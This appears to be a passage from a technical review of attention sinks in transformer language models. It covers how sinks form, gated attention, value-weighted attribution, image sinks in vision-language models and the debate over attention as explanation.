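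The sink can also move to another token. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and 2% on the first. Peng and colleagues found that removing the start-of-text marker lowered the sink rate from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 87% to 2% in Mistral 7B. They attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which limits attention to recent tokens. In long texts the first token falls outside the window, so the sink came to depend on the marker itself instead of its position.

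### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments don't show whether a softmax model could learn to work without sinks if it were trained differently. Ran-Milo proves that for some tasks it could not. The task in the proof is modeled on the apostrophe head. Each sequence begins with a fixed start marker and contains one trigger token at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the start marker, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. The tokens' contents are independent random numbers from a continuous distribution with bounded density, and the start marker has no content. The proof measures a model by its largest error on any possible input.

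By the theorem, an accurate model with a single softmax attention layer must have a sink. For any small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the model's error is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the start marker receives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at every position except the trigger.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a nearly perfect model leaves a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at some position without a trigger.
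2. The output there must be almost zero, so the value matrix must map those tokens almost to zero. In effect, it erases them.
3. Because the contents are random and independent, the erased tokens include two that differ clearly in one coordinate and agree in all others.
4. Put each of these two tokens between a start marker and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the tokens, but the model has erased both tokens and can't tell them apart.

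The trigger's own value vector can't correct the model's output in the coordinate the proof uses, because it only moves the output along one fixed direction, which has no component in that coordinate.

The argument relies on only two properties of softmax: the weights add up to at least some positive constant, and adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one. Attention based on ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, lacks the first property. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU layer that solves the task exactly. At the trigger, the layer gives every token except the start marker the same positive score and divides by the number of those tokens to average them. At all other positions, the weights and the output are zero.

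Results from small trained models were consistent with the theorem. On sequences of 16 tokens, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the start marker wherever there was no trigger, while the ReLU model put almost none there and was about as accurate. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position, and Ran-Milo found a head without a sink in a model with four layers of four heads each.

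It is unclear how many of the sinks in a large language model arise from this necessity. The theorem requires the head's output to be almost exactly zero, whereas a real head can probably produce a small output that later layers ignore or cancel. Still, the theorem gives a reason to doubt fixes that keep softmax and only penalise attention to the first token. Ran-Milo expects these fixes to make it harder for the head to stay idle, or to move the sink to another token, head or layer.

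### Other reasons for sinks

Normalization explains why an idle head must put its attention somewhere, but not why so many heads are idle. Barbero and colleagues offer a reason, arguing that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink blends very little. In their experiments, the strength of the sinks depended on context length, the number of layers and how the training data combined documents.

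Attention may also pile up on uninformative tokens because nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied one design choice at a time. The standard model had a sink rate of 46.0%. Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, which excludes those with a short context, lowered the rate to 13.0%, and the model predicted text equally well. Both models used ordinary softmax, so normalization alone doesn't determine how common sinks are. Sun and colleagues suggest that a sink lets a head with access to the whole text ignore distant parts when they don't help.

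Larger attention heads also form sinks more often. Raising the number of entries in each query and key from 8 to 128 increased the sink rate from 4.1% to 46.0%. Sun and colleagues think larger heads have more room to separate the sink's key from all other keys, and so can give it a much higher score.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, offer a geometric explanation in which sinks serve as fixed reference points, like the origin of a map. They accept that the sum-to-one rule favours concentrated attention, but they think that positional encoding, the way a model represents word order, determines where attention concentrates. In the common rotary method, the model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, and the first token's angle is zero. However, sinks don't require explicit positional encoding. Gu and colleagues found them in a model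 without it, at a rate of 20% compared with 18% for the rotary version.

Attention sinks may have no single mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces that model's sink to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's processing of the positional encoding, and the matrix that produces the keys. Yet models that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks. We would expect this if the task and the normalization create the pressure to form sinks, and training forms them with whatever parts are available.

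### Massive activations are a separate phenomenon

Sink tokens often have *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few entries of their residual-stream vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these values appear abruptly in one layer instead of building up gradually. Sun and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately. The fourth block adds the large values, and the 62nd cancels them with equally large values of the opposite sign. Of the 32,000 tokens in this model's vocabulary, 31,887 acquire massive activations when they come first in the input.

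Massive activations could produce sinks through normalization. If a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,000 and the rest equal to 1, RMSNorm turns the large entry into about 64 and the others into about 0.03, which removes nearly everything specific to the token. If the same few entries are always the large ones, the normalized vector is almost the same in every text, and so is the key that an attention head computes from it. The head can then learn queries that give this key a high score.

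Sinks don't depend on very large activations, though. Sun and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter model with different ways of normalizing its vectors. Adding an extra RMSNorm after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink rate nearly unchanged at 44.7%. Replacing normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately reduced the largest activation to 153, and the sink rate rose to 61.0%. In the model trained only on positions from 1,024 onwards, the largest activation grew to 38,470 while the sink rate dropped to 13.0%.

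Baroni and colleagues got a similar result by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium through fine-tuning. In the original model, the first token's vector grew to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, its length stayed between about 300 and 500 in all layers, but the sink rate fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. The fine-tuning began with a model that already had sinks, so this experiment shows that sinks can survive without an inflated first token. The models that Sun and colleagues trained from scratch show that sinks can also form without one.

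The causation may even run the other way. During training, each token that attends to the sink also sends a gradient back to the sink's value vector, so the gradients pile up there:

$$\nabla_{v_1} \mathcal{L} = \sum_t A_{t,1}\, g_t$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $t$. RMSNorm weakens the gradients that pass back through it, and the weakening is stronger for longer vectors. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, therefore suggest that a sink token develops massive activations because they dampen its gradients. To test this, they multiplied each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2 + C)$, where $C$ is a positive number. This factor reduces the gradients for short value vectors, such as those of sinks, but doesn't enter the calculation of the attention weights. The models kept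 their sinks and had smaller activations on the first token, as the hypothesis predicts. So far the evidence comes from models with only 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters.

### Architectures that let a head stay idle

If sinks are a makeshift off switch, a model with a proper switch shouldn't need them. *Gated attention* supplies one by multiplying the head's output $Y$ by a gate that depends on the current token's normalized residual-stream vector $X$:

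$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

The matrix $W_\theta$ is learned. A gate near zero silences the head wherever its attention goes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion parameters. Without gates, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and with gates it received 4.8%. In one layer its share fell from 83% to 4%. These figures are shares of attention, not sink rates, but sink rates fall just as sharply:

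| Change to attention | Study | Sink rate before | Sink rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid without normalization, 1 billion parameters | Gu and colleagues | 45.1% | 2.5% |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | Sun and colleagues | 46.0% | 6.4% |
| One input-dependent gate shared by all heads | Sun and colleagues | 46.0% | 31.2% |
| Learned gate for each head that ignores the input | Sun and colleagues | 46.0% | 41.3% |
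| Gated attention, 1 billion parameters | Peng and colleagues | 54.1% | 0.5% |

In the table, a gate that can't respond to the input hardly reduces sinks, and a gate that switches all heads on or off together doesn't help much either. A sink silences individual heads depending on the input, and a gate replaces it only if it can do the same.

Making sinks easier to form can improve a model, just as removing them can. Peng and colleagues reserved some entries of the residual stream for the first token so that heads could detect it more easily. This raised the sink rate from 54.1% to 71.3% and the average score on six benchmarks from 52.3 to 54.6. They conclude that forming a sink early helps training. But gated attention, with hardly any sinks, also reached 54.6, so the benefit may come from giving heads a reliable way to idle, with or without a sink.

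Another solution keeps softmax but adds a learned number $b$ to the scores. This number takes up attention without belonging to any token:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \sigma\!\Big(\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - b\Big) \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the second equality, which shows that adding the learned term is equivalent to multiplying ordinary softmax by a gate. Suppose $b = 5$ and all ten tokens in a text score 0. The gate is then σ(2.3 − 5) = 0.06, so the head outputs almost nothing. If one token's score rises to 8, the gate opens to 0.95. Unlike in ordinary softmax, adding a constant to all the token scores changes the output, because $b$ stays the same. Fixing $b$ at zero gives "softmax-off-by-one", in which a head's output can be close to zero only if all its scores are strongly negative.

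OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS uses such a term in every attention head. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how the model discards the share of attention that goes to the learned term and doesn't rescale the rest. Su and colleagues name Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with a learned term. Peng and colleagues count gated attention among the few recent changes to attention that developers have adopted.

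Attention maps from models with a learned term can be misleading, because the weights on the actual tokens no longer add up to one. In the example with ten equal scores, each token has a weight of 0.006. If plotting software rescales the weights to add up to one, it will show 0.10 for each token, making a nearly inactive head look fully active.

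## How much an attended token contributes

An attention map shows a head's weights but not the vectors that the weights multiply. When a head updates the token at position $i$, it adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $\tilde v_j$ is that token's value vector after the head's final matrix.

In the earlier example of a head that puts a weight of 0.90 on one token and 0.01 on each of ten others, the first token might be a sink with a value vector of length 0.1, while the other ten have value vectors of length 1 that all point the same way. The sink's term in the sum then has length 0.09, and the other terms have length 0.01 each, or 0.10 together. The sink therefore supplies 47% of the total length of the terms, and the other ten tokens supply 53%, although they received only a tenth of the attention.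 The effective number of tokens is about 4.0 when computed from these shares, compared with 1.2 when computed from the attention weights.

### Weighting by length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this correction, *value-weighted attention*, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and tested it on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's heads put large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, but the resulting terms were short. The larger the weight on this marker, the shorter its value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The relation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06). This explains why changing the marker's attention weight had hardly affected BERT's predictions in earlier experiments.

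The correction is modest for most tokens, since the length of the value vectors within a head typically varied by about 22% around the average. But common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank. For attention weights, the correlation with frequency rank was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors, which an attention map doesn't show.

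Kobayashi and colleagues also checked the correction against human judgement. In a German-to-English translation model, they matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, or the largest weight times length, and compared the pairs with those that people had marked. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% by weight and 25.0% with the correction. The corrected map is more plausible, but this test doesn't show that the highlighted words produced the translation. Long terms also don't guarantee a sensible map. When they matched German words with the English word the model was about to write, instead of the one it had just read, the layer with the longest terms had an error rate of 83.0%, against an average of 62.9% for all layers.

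### Adding direction

Two long vectors can cancel each other, so length alone can exaggerate what a token adds. *Contribution Weights* therefore measures how far each term reaches in the direction of the head's output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; w_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = w_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A negative contribution weight means that the token's value vector points partly in the opposite direction to the output. The contribution weights of all tokens add up to one, because the weighted value vectors add up to the output. If $o_i$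 is the output of the whole attention module, contribution weights can be compared between heads, and they add up to one across all heads and tokens.

In the example, the result depends strongly on where the sink's value vector points:

| Sink's direction, compared with the other ten | Length of the output | Sink's share | Share of each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
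| Right angle | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Opposite | 0.01 | −9 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the shares still add up to one (−9 + 10 × 1), but each of the ten tokens appears to supply the entire output. This happens because the terms nearly cancel and the formula divides by the squared length of the small output that remains. Rescaling the absolute values to add up to one gives 0.47 and 0.05 again, which looks reasonable but hides the cancellation. Shares near or above one are therefore worth checking against the length of the output before reading them as fractions. Complete opposition is an extreme case, however. With a cosine of −0.2, which is typical of Llama 3.1 8B, the sink's share would be 0.43.

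*Contribution Weights* finds that the first token in that model receives 71% of the attention on average but has a contribution weight of 0.14. In a smaller Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the figures are 63% and 0.24. A weight of 0.14 is still large for one token in a long text, so the sink is smaller after the correction but still present.

When the first token is excluded, the correction increases the measured concentration among the remaining tokens. Their average entropy is 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for weight times length, and 2.27 for contribution weights. An entropy of 2.61 corresponds to about 14 tokens with equal shares, and 2.27 to about 10. Some tokens that receive a fair amount of attention add little to the output because their value vectors are nearly at right angles to it. Attention maps therefore overstate the sink's share and make the other tokens' contributions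 look more evenly spread than they are.

Direction also matters more than length for these tokens. Attention weights alone account for 45% of the variance in their contribution weights. Multiplying them by length raises this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raises it to 83%. For the first token, the attention weight accounts for only 8%.

### What happens when tokens are removed

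A measure that better describes a head's output may not better identify what the model relies on. *Contribution Weights* tests this with Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. For every head, the researchers ranked the tokens by their average contribution to later positions and set the value vectors of the top or bottom fraction to zero. They did this one layer at a time, in order, so each layer's input reflected the earlier removals. Within a layer, the attention weights did not change, so the removed tokens' share was not redistributed to the remaining tokens.

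The researchers measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and removing the bottom tokens should raise it only a little. On maths word problems, contribution weights did best in both tests, at every removal rate and for all four models, and raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying by length helped, and adding direction helped most. When contribution weights determined which tokens to drop, Llama 3.1 8B could also lose more of them and keep its accuracy on tests such as MMLU and BoolQ. The advantage was less consistent when the researchers ranked tokens across all layers at once, but it held in most conditions.

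However, the researchers exempted sinks from removal in these experiments, counting as a sink every token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the start-of-text marker. They did this because deleting sinks damages the model so badly that it would obscure the comparison. In an appendix without this exemption, removing the tokens with the most attention makes the models collapse at once, whereas removing those with the largest contribution weights degrades them gradually.

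The paper treats the collapse as evidence against attention weights, since they select structural tokens instead of meaningful ones. But a ranking does well on this test if it finds the tokens whose removal does the most damage, and attention weights do this best. Removing sinks also damaged Qwen3-8B, which has several. Most of the measures ranked some of its sinks among the least important tokens, so the model deteriorated early when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked tokens. The evidence supports using contribution weights to rank ordinary tokens, but a model can still depend on a sink with a small contribution weight.

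### Changing the attention map without changing the answer

A vision-language model divides an image into patches and processes them as tokens alongside the text. People often read its attention map as a record of which patches it used. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined ten such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. Their main benchmark, V\*, contains questions about small details in large photographs, with a box marking the relevant object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. In seven models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest. In the other three, they received at most 12%.

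The language model seems to affect the sinks' share of attention more than the vision encoder does. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks held 2% of the attention within the image in the first and 24% in the second.

The image sinks all have keys that point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink, which is usually the first token of the prompt. To test whether this direction causes the attention, Zhang and colleagues gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens in each of four models. The tokens' combined share of the attention within the image rose from almost nothing to between 91% and 97%. Random keys of the same length gave them at most 9%, once the researchers had adjusted for an offset in Pixtral's keys.

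The researchers then removed the sinks from the map with a small edit to their keys. Let $\hat u$ be the direction of the text sink's key, with length 1. For each image token whose key points closely enough along $\hat u$, the edit is

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \big(\langle k_j,\hat u\rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'},\hat u\rangle\big)\,\hat u$$

where the median covers all image tokens. This gives the sink's key the same component along $\hat u$ as a typical image token's, and leaves the rest of the key, all queries and all value vectors unchanged. The edit applies in every layer unless it would affect more than 2% of the image tokens. Four of the models with sinks let every layer attend to the whole prompt, and in these the map changed drastically while the answers hardly did:

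| Model | Largest share of one image token | Most-attended image token lies in the box | Accuracy | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.25 → 0.04 | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.24 → 0.05 | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.34 → 0.05 | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

The relevant object ranked first more often because the sinks no longer outranked it, not because it gained attention. The attention that the sinks lost went to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points.

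The value vectors explain why the answers survived the edit. In the layer where they were strongest, the image sinks held 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image, but their combined term was only 0.03 to 0.16 times as long as the attention output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and pointed in a similar direction to the text sink's (cosine 0.7 to 0.8), so the head adds almost the same vector after the edit moves their attention to the text sink. The experiment shows that the model can use one sink in place of another, but it doesn't show that the model could work without sinks.

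Misreading the map can lead a model to enlarge the wrong part of an image. When a model was uncertain, Zhang and colleagues let it look again at an enlarged view of the region it had attended to most. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this region contained the centre of the relevant object 22% of the time with the original map and 90% with the edited one. Across the 28 model and benchmark combinations tested with both maps, the second look raised accuracy by 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the edited one.

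Deleting the most-attended tokens from the map is a poor substitute. In the three models without strong sinks, 25% to 86% of the tokens above the 100-fold threshold lay inside the box, so many of them marked the object in question. The key edit can also reduce accuracy. Qwen3-VL-2B lost 7 points, apparently because the edit created a new sink in an early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited recovered most of the loss.

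### Gemma-4's image sinks do contribute

The three Gemma-4 models have equally striking attention maps, but their image sinks play a different role. Most of their layers attend only within a sliding window, and in these tests the text sink was too far before the question to fall inside it. In the sliding-window layers with the strongest sinks, a few image tokens received 63% to 81% of the attention within the image. Their value vectors had ordinary lengths, and their combined contribution was 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the whole attention output. The ratio can exceed one because the other tokens' contributions partly cancel those of the sinks.

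Removing the sinks' term also changed the output's direction. The cosine between the outputs with and without the term was 0.67 in the largest Gemma-4 model and 0.02 in the smallest, compared with at least 0.98 in the four models in the table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4 reads its image sinks. The measurement shows that these tokens dominate the output of their layers, but it doesn't show which details of the picture they carry, because a long vector that was the same for every picture would give the same ratio.

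To find out why image tokens become sinks, the researchers reduced the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fit in the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image received 37–49%. The image sinks therefore seem to substitute for text outside the window. However, the smaller image is also coarser, and the attention spread across the earlier text instead of concentrating on the text sink.

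The key edit is less informative for Gemma-4 because it barely reduced the concentration of attention. In the largest model, the top image token's share fell only from 0.15 to 0.13. The output still changed more than in the other model families, and the smallest model gave a different answer to 22% of the questions. On HR-Bench 4K, another set of detailed images, the edit hardly changed Gemma-4's output probabilities, and the researchers have not found out why.

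### Are sinks idle, or do they suppress other tokens?

A sink lowers the other tokens' contributions simply by taking up weight. Researchers disagree about whether its own value vector does anything useful. Kobayashi and colleagues' results for BERT suggest that the vector is a harmless leftover. Gu and colleagues' experiment with an extra key supports this view, since in most heads the sink moved to that key, whose value vector was exactly zero. *Contribution Weights* argues instead that the sink's value vector cancels unwanted contributions from the many other tokens with small weights.

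Both sides can cite the same measurements. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary token's, and it tended to point slightly away from the others, with a median cosine between −0.1 and −0.2.

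A small calculation shows what such a vector can do. Suppose the sink's vector has length 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2 with every other value vector, while the others have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with each other. If the sink has weight $a$ and many other tokens share the rest equally, the squared length of the output is approximately

$$\lVert o\rVert^2 \approx 0.01a^2 - 0.04a(1-a) + 0.2(1-a)^2$$

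The output is shortest at $a = 0.88$, where its length is 0.080. At this point the sink's vector cancels 73% of what the other tokens add along their shared direction. But it also adds a component at right angles to that direction, so the output is longer than it would be if the sink's vector were zero (0.054).

*Contribution Weights* cites as evidence against a merely passive sink that the output is shortest at a weight below 1. This isn't decisive, because a sink vector at right angles to the others would also produce a minimum below 1, at 0.95 in this example. The paper also observes that, once the sink's vector is zero, weak head outputs fall within the range of directions of ordinary value vectors. This is almost guaranteed, since the output is then a sum of ordinary value vectors with positive weights.

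The intervention is stronger evidence. Shrinking the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B steadily raised perplexity, so the model depends on this vector. But this dependence may not come from suppression. If the sink's value vector is much the same in every text, later layers may have adapted to it as a constant offset, and shrinking it would then disrupt them whatever its direction. Removing only the part that opposes the other tokens would test for suppression more directly.

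Zhang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the text sink isn't negligible. In the four models in the table, its term was 0.38 to 0.66 times as long as the attention output. A short vector with a large weight can make up much of an output that is itself short. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink was the most frequent source of the longest term in about 60% of heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 51% in Gemma 7B. In the other three models, no token stood out as the most frequent source in the largest group of heads. The longest term doesn't necessarily supply most of the output. In the opening example, the sink's term is by far the longest, but the other ten tokens together add more.

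The two views are compatible if "idle" means that the head passes on little information about the particular text. The sink's vector could be necessary for this and still carry almost no information.

Some tokens that collect attention may not be idle in either sense. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a classifier to recognise false answers from how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens, called sinks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the classifier relied most on middle layers, where the attention output vectors for false and correct answers also differed most in length. The researchers attribute this to "computationally active" sinks with long value vectors. Many of the lower-ranked sinks were in the generated answer rather than the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the finding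 is a correlation, but it is another reason to measure a heavily attended token's value vector before dismissing the token.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients, and the change in output when the word is left out. For film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 and 0.30 respectively, where 1 means perfect agreement. For posts about hockey and baseball, they were between 0.05 and 0.14. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 for both datasets.

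Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones without changing the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the network gave the same score. They argued that if both sets of weights fit the prediction, neither can be trusted to show which word was responsible.

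Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the second argument because Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

They also found that some datasets were unsuitable for answering the question. Forcing the network to attend equally to every word lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, so attention hardly mattered there. On diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. For these records, they then gave the learned weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. It scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model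 trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words mattered.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists corrections for the length of value vectors among the responses to Jain and Wallace. It also cites Bastings and Filippova's objection that researchers already have methods designed to measure a word's influence and don't need to make attention do this. According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, both original positions rest mainly on experiments, and some later work finds that the answer depends on the task.

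Value vectors account for part of the disagreement. Moving weight $\delta$ from token $a$ to token $b$ changes a head's output by $\delta(\tilde v_b - \tilde v_a)$, which is close to zero if the two value vectors are similar or both very short. Even when the value vectors all differ, changes to several weights can cancel out. If a head's value vectors have 64 entries and the text has 122 tokens, there are at least 57 independent ways to change the weights slightly while keeping their sum and the head's output the same. Some alternative attention maps therefore exist whatever the model has learned.

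Zhang and colleagues' key edit is a more realistic example than the ones Jain and Wallace constructed, because it applies one rule to all images and the model computes the new weights itself. The edit confirms that very different maps can accompany the same answer. But the edited maps often highlighted the relevant object, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention contains useful information.

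Even corrected for value vectors, an attention map doesn't explain the model's answer. A contribution weight describes a token's part in the output of one head or layer, and later layers may depend more on a short vector than on a long one. A token's value vector can also contain information that earlier layers copied from other tokens. In "The Colosseum is in", a late head could draw mostly on the word "in" because an earlier head had already moved the landmark's location there. The contribution weight would then be largest for "in", and only patching the earlier positions would reveal that the answer came from "Colosseum".

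## How attention hides the influence of tokens that share a job

When several tokens carry the same information, an attention head can lose any one of them and still produce nearly the same output, because softmax shifts the lost weight to the remaining tokens. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this *attention self-repair*. In the paper's example, a head gives three tokens the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the tokens' values are (1, 1, 0), so the output is 1. Ablating the first token's score, by making it so low that the token gets no weight, changes the weights to (0, 1, 0) and leaves the output at 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. Testing the first two tokens one at a time therefore makes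 each seem unimportant, although together they produce the whole output.

This self-repair happens only when the intervention comes before the softmax. If the first token's *weight* is set to zero afterward, the other weights don't increase to compensate, and the output falls to 0.5. Self-repair therefore hides components that determine the scores through the queries and keys, while components that supply content through the value vectors keep their gradients.

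### Why the gradient nearly vanishes

Let $z_j$ be the attention scores, $w_j$ the weights and $M$ the measured output. Let $g_j = \partial M/\partial w_j$ be the effect of extra weight on token $j$ while the other weights stay the same. Raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial z_j} = w_j(1-w_j), \qquad \frac{\partial w_k}{\partial z_j} = -w_j w_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

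By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_j} = w_j(1-w_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\neq j} w_j w_k\, g_k = w_j \sum_{k} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The last expression compares token $j$ with every other token. If the tokens that receive attention all have the same $g$, raising token $j$'s score adds exactly as much through token $j$ as it removes through the others, so the gradient is zero however large $w_j$ is.

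Edin and colleagues turn this into a proposition. Choose a small threshold $\varepsilon$ and call a token significant if its weight exceeds it. The assumption is that extra weight on any significant token would change the output by the same amount. Identical value vectors guarantee this, but the vectors may differ in ways that don't affect the output. The gradient of a significant token's score is then at most

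$$\varepsilon\, w_j \sum_{k\ \text{negligible}} |g_j - g_k|$$

Only negligible tokens, each with weight at most $\varepsilon$, remain in the sum. In real models the $g$ values are similar rather than equal, so the gradient is small but not zero.

Suppose the three scores are 3.2, 3.2 and 0, which gives weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the values are again 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.98. Each of the first two scores has a gradient of 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0098. The third score has the largest gradient in absolute terms, 0.02 × (0 − 0.98) = −0.0196, even though its token contributes nothing to the output.

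Suppose the network also has a second head, which gives half its attention to one useful token with a value of 1 and half to a sink with a value of 0. The useful token's score has a gradient of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The three useful tokens in the two heads contribute 0.49, 0.49 and 0.50 to the output, so their effective number is 3.0. But the second head's token has 93% of the total score gradient, which gives an effective number of 1.2. A researcher who keeps only the strongest connections by this measure would drop both tokens that share a job and conclude that a single token matters. Exact ablation of one score at a time doesn't correct this, because ablating either useful token's score in the first head lowers the output by only 0.02, compared with 0.50 for the useful token in the second.

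### Saturated attention is a different problem

A gradient through softmax can also vanish because a single token has nearly all the weight. If one of two tokens has a score 6 higher than the other, its weight is 0.9975, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.0025. A patch that changes the difference to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. The gradient therefore greatly underestimates the patch's effect, even though the patch has a large effect on its own.

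AtP\*, the improved version of attribution patching that *AtP* introduced, avoids this error by recomputing the softmax exactly. For a patched query, it combines the new query with the original keys and multiplies each change in weight by that weight's gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_k \big(w_k^{\text{patched}} - w_k\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_k}$$

For a patched key, it does the same for every query that can attend to that key and adds up the results. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes through the model.

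*AtP** tested the correction on the language model Pythia-12B, using a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a contrasting one about Beijing and China. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, including many whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Recomputing the weights greatly reduced the number of these misses and accounted for most of the improvement in this test. A second change, which handles direct and indirect effects that cancel, contributed less.

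The correction doesn't remove self-repair. In the example with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), ablating the first score changes the weights by (−0.5, +0.5, 0). Multiplying these changes by the values (1, 1, 0) and summing gives zero, which is the exact effect of that ablation. Neither weight is saturated on its own, since the softmax slope is steepest at 0.5, but the two tokens are saturated as a group because together they hold all the attention. *AtP* treats the effect of patching one component as the true value to estimate, and acknowledges that this gives less credit to components whose loss later ones compensate for.

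### Raising the temperature in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' method, *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), aims to capture the effect of changing several scores at once. It runs the model normally but changes how gradients flow back through it. To address self-repair, GIM uses a *temperature-adjusted softmax gradient*, which recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass and uses these flatter weights in the softmax gradient. Tokens that had little weight gain some, so each token is compared with more tokens that carry different information, and the differences no longer vanish.

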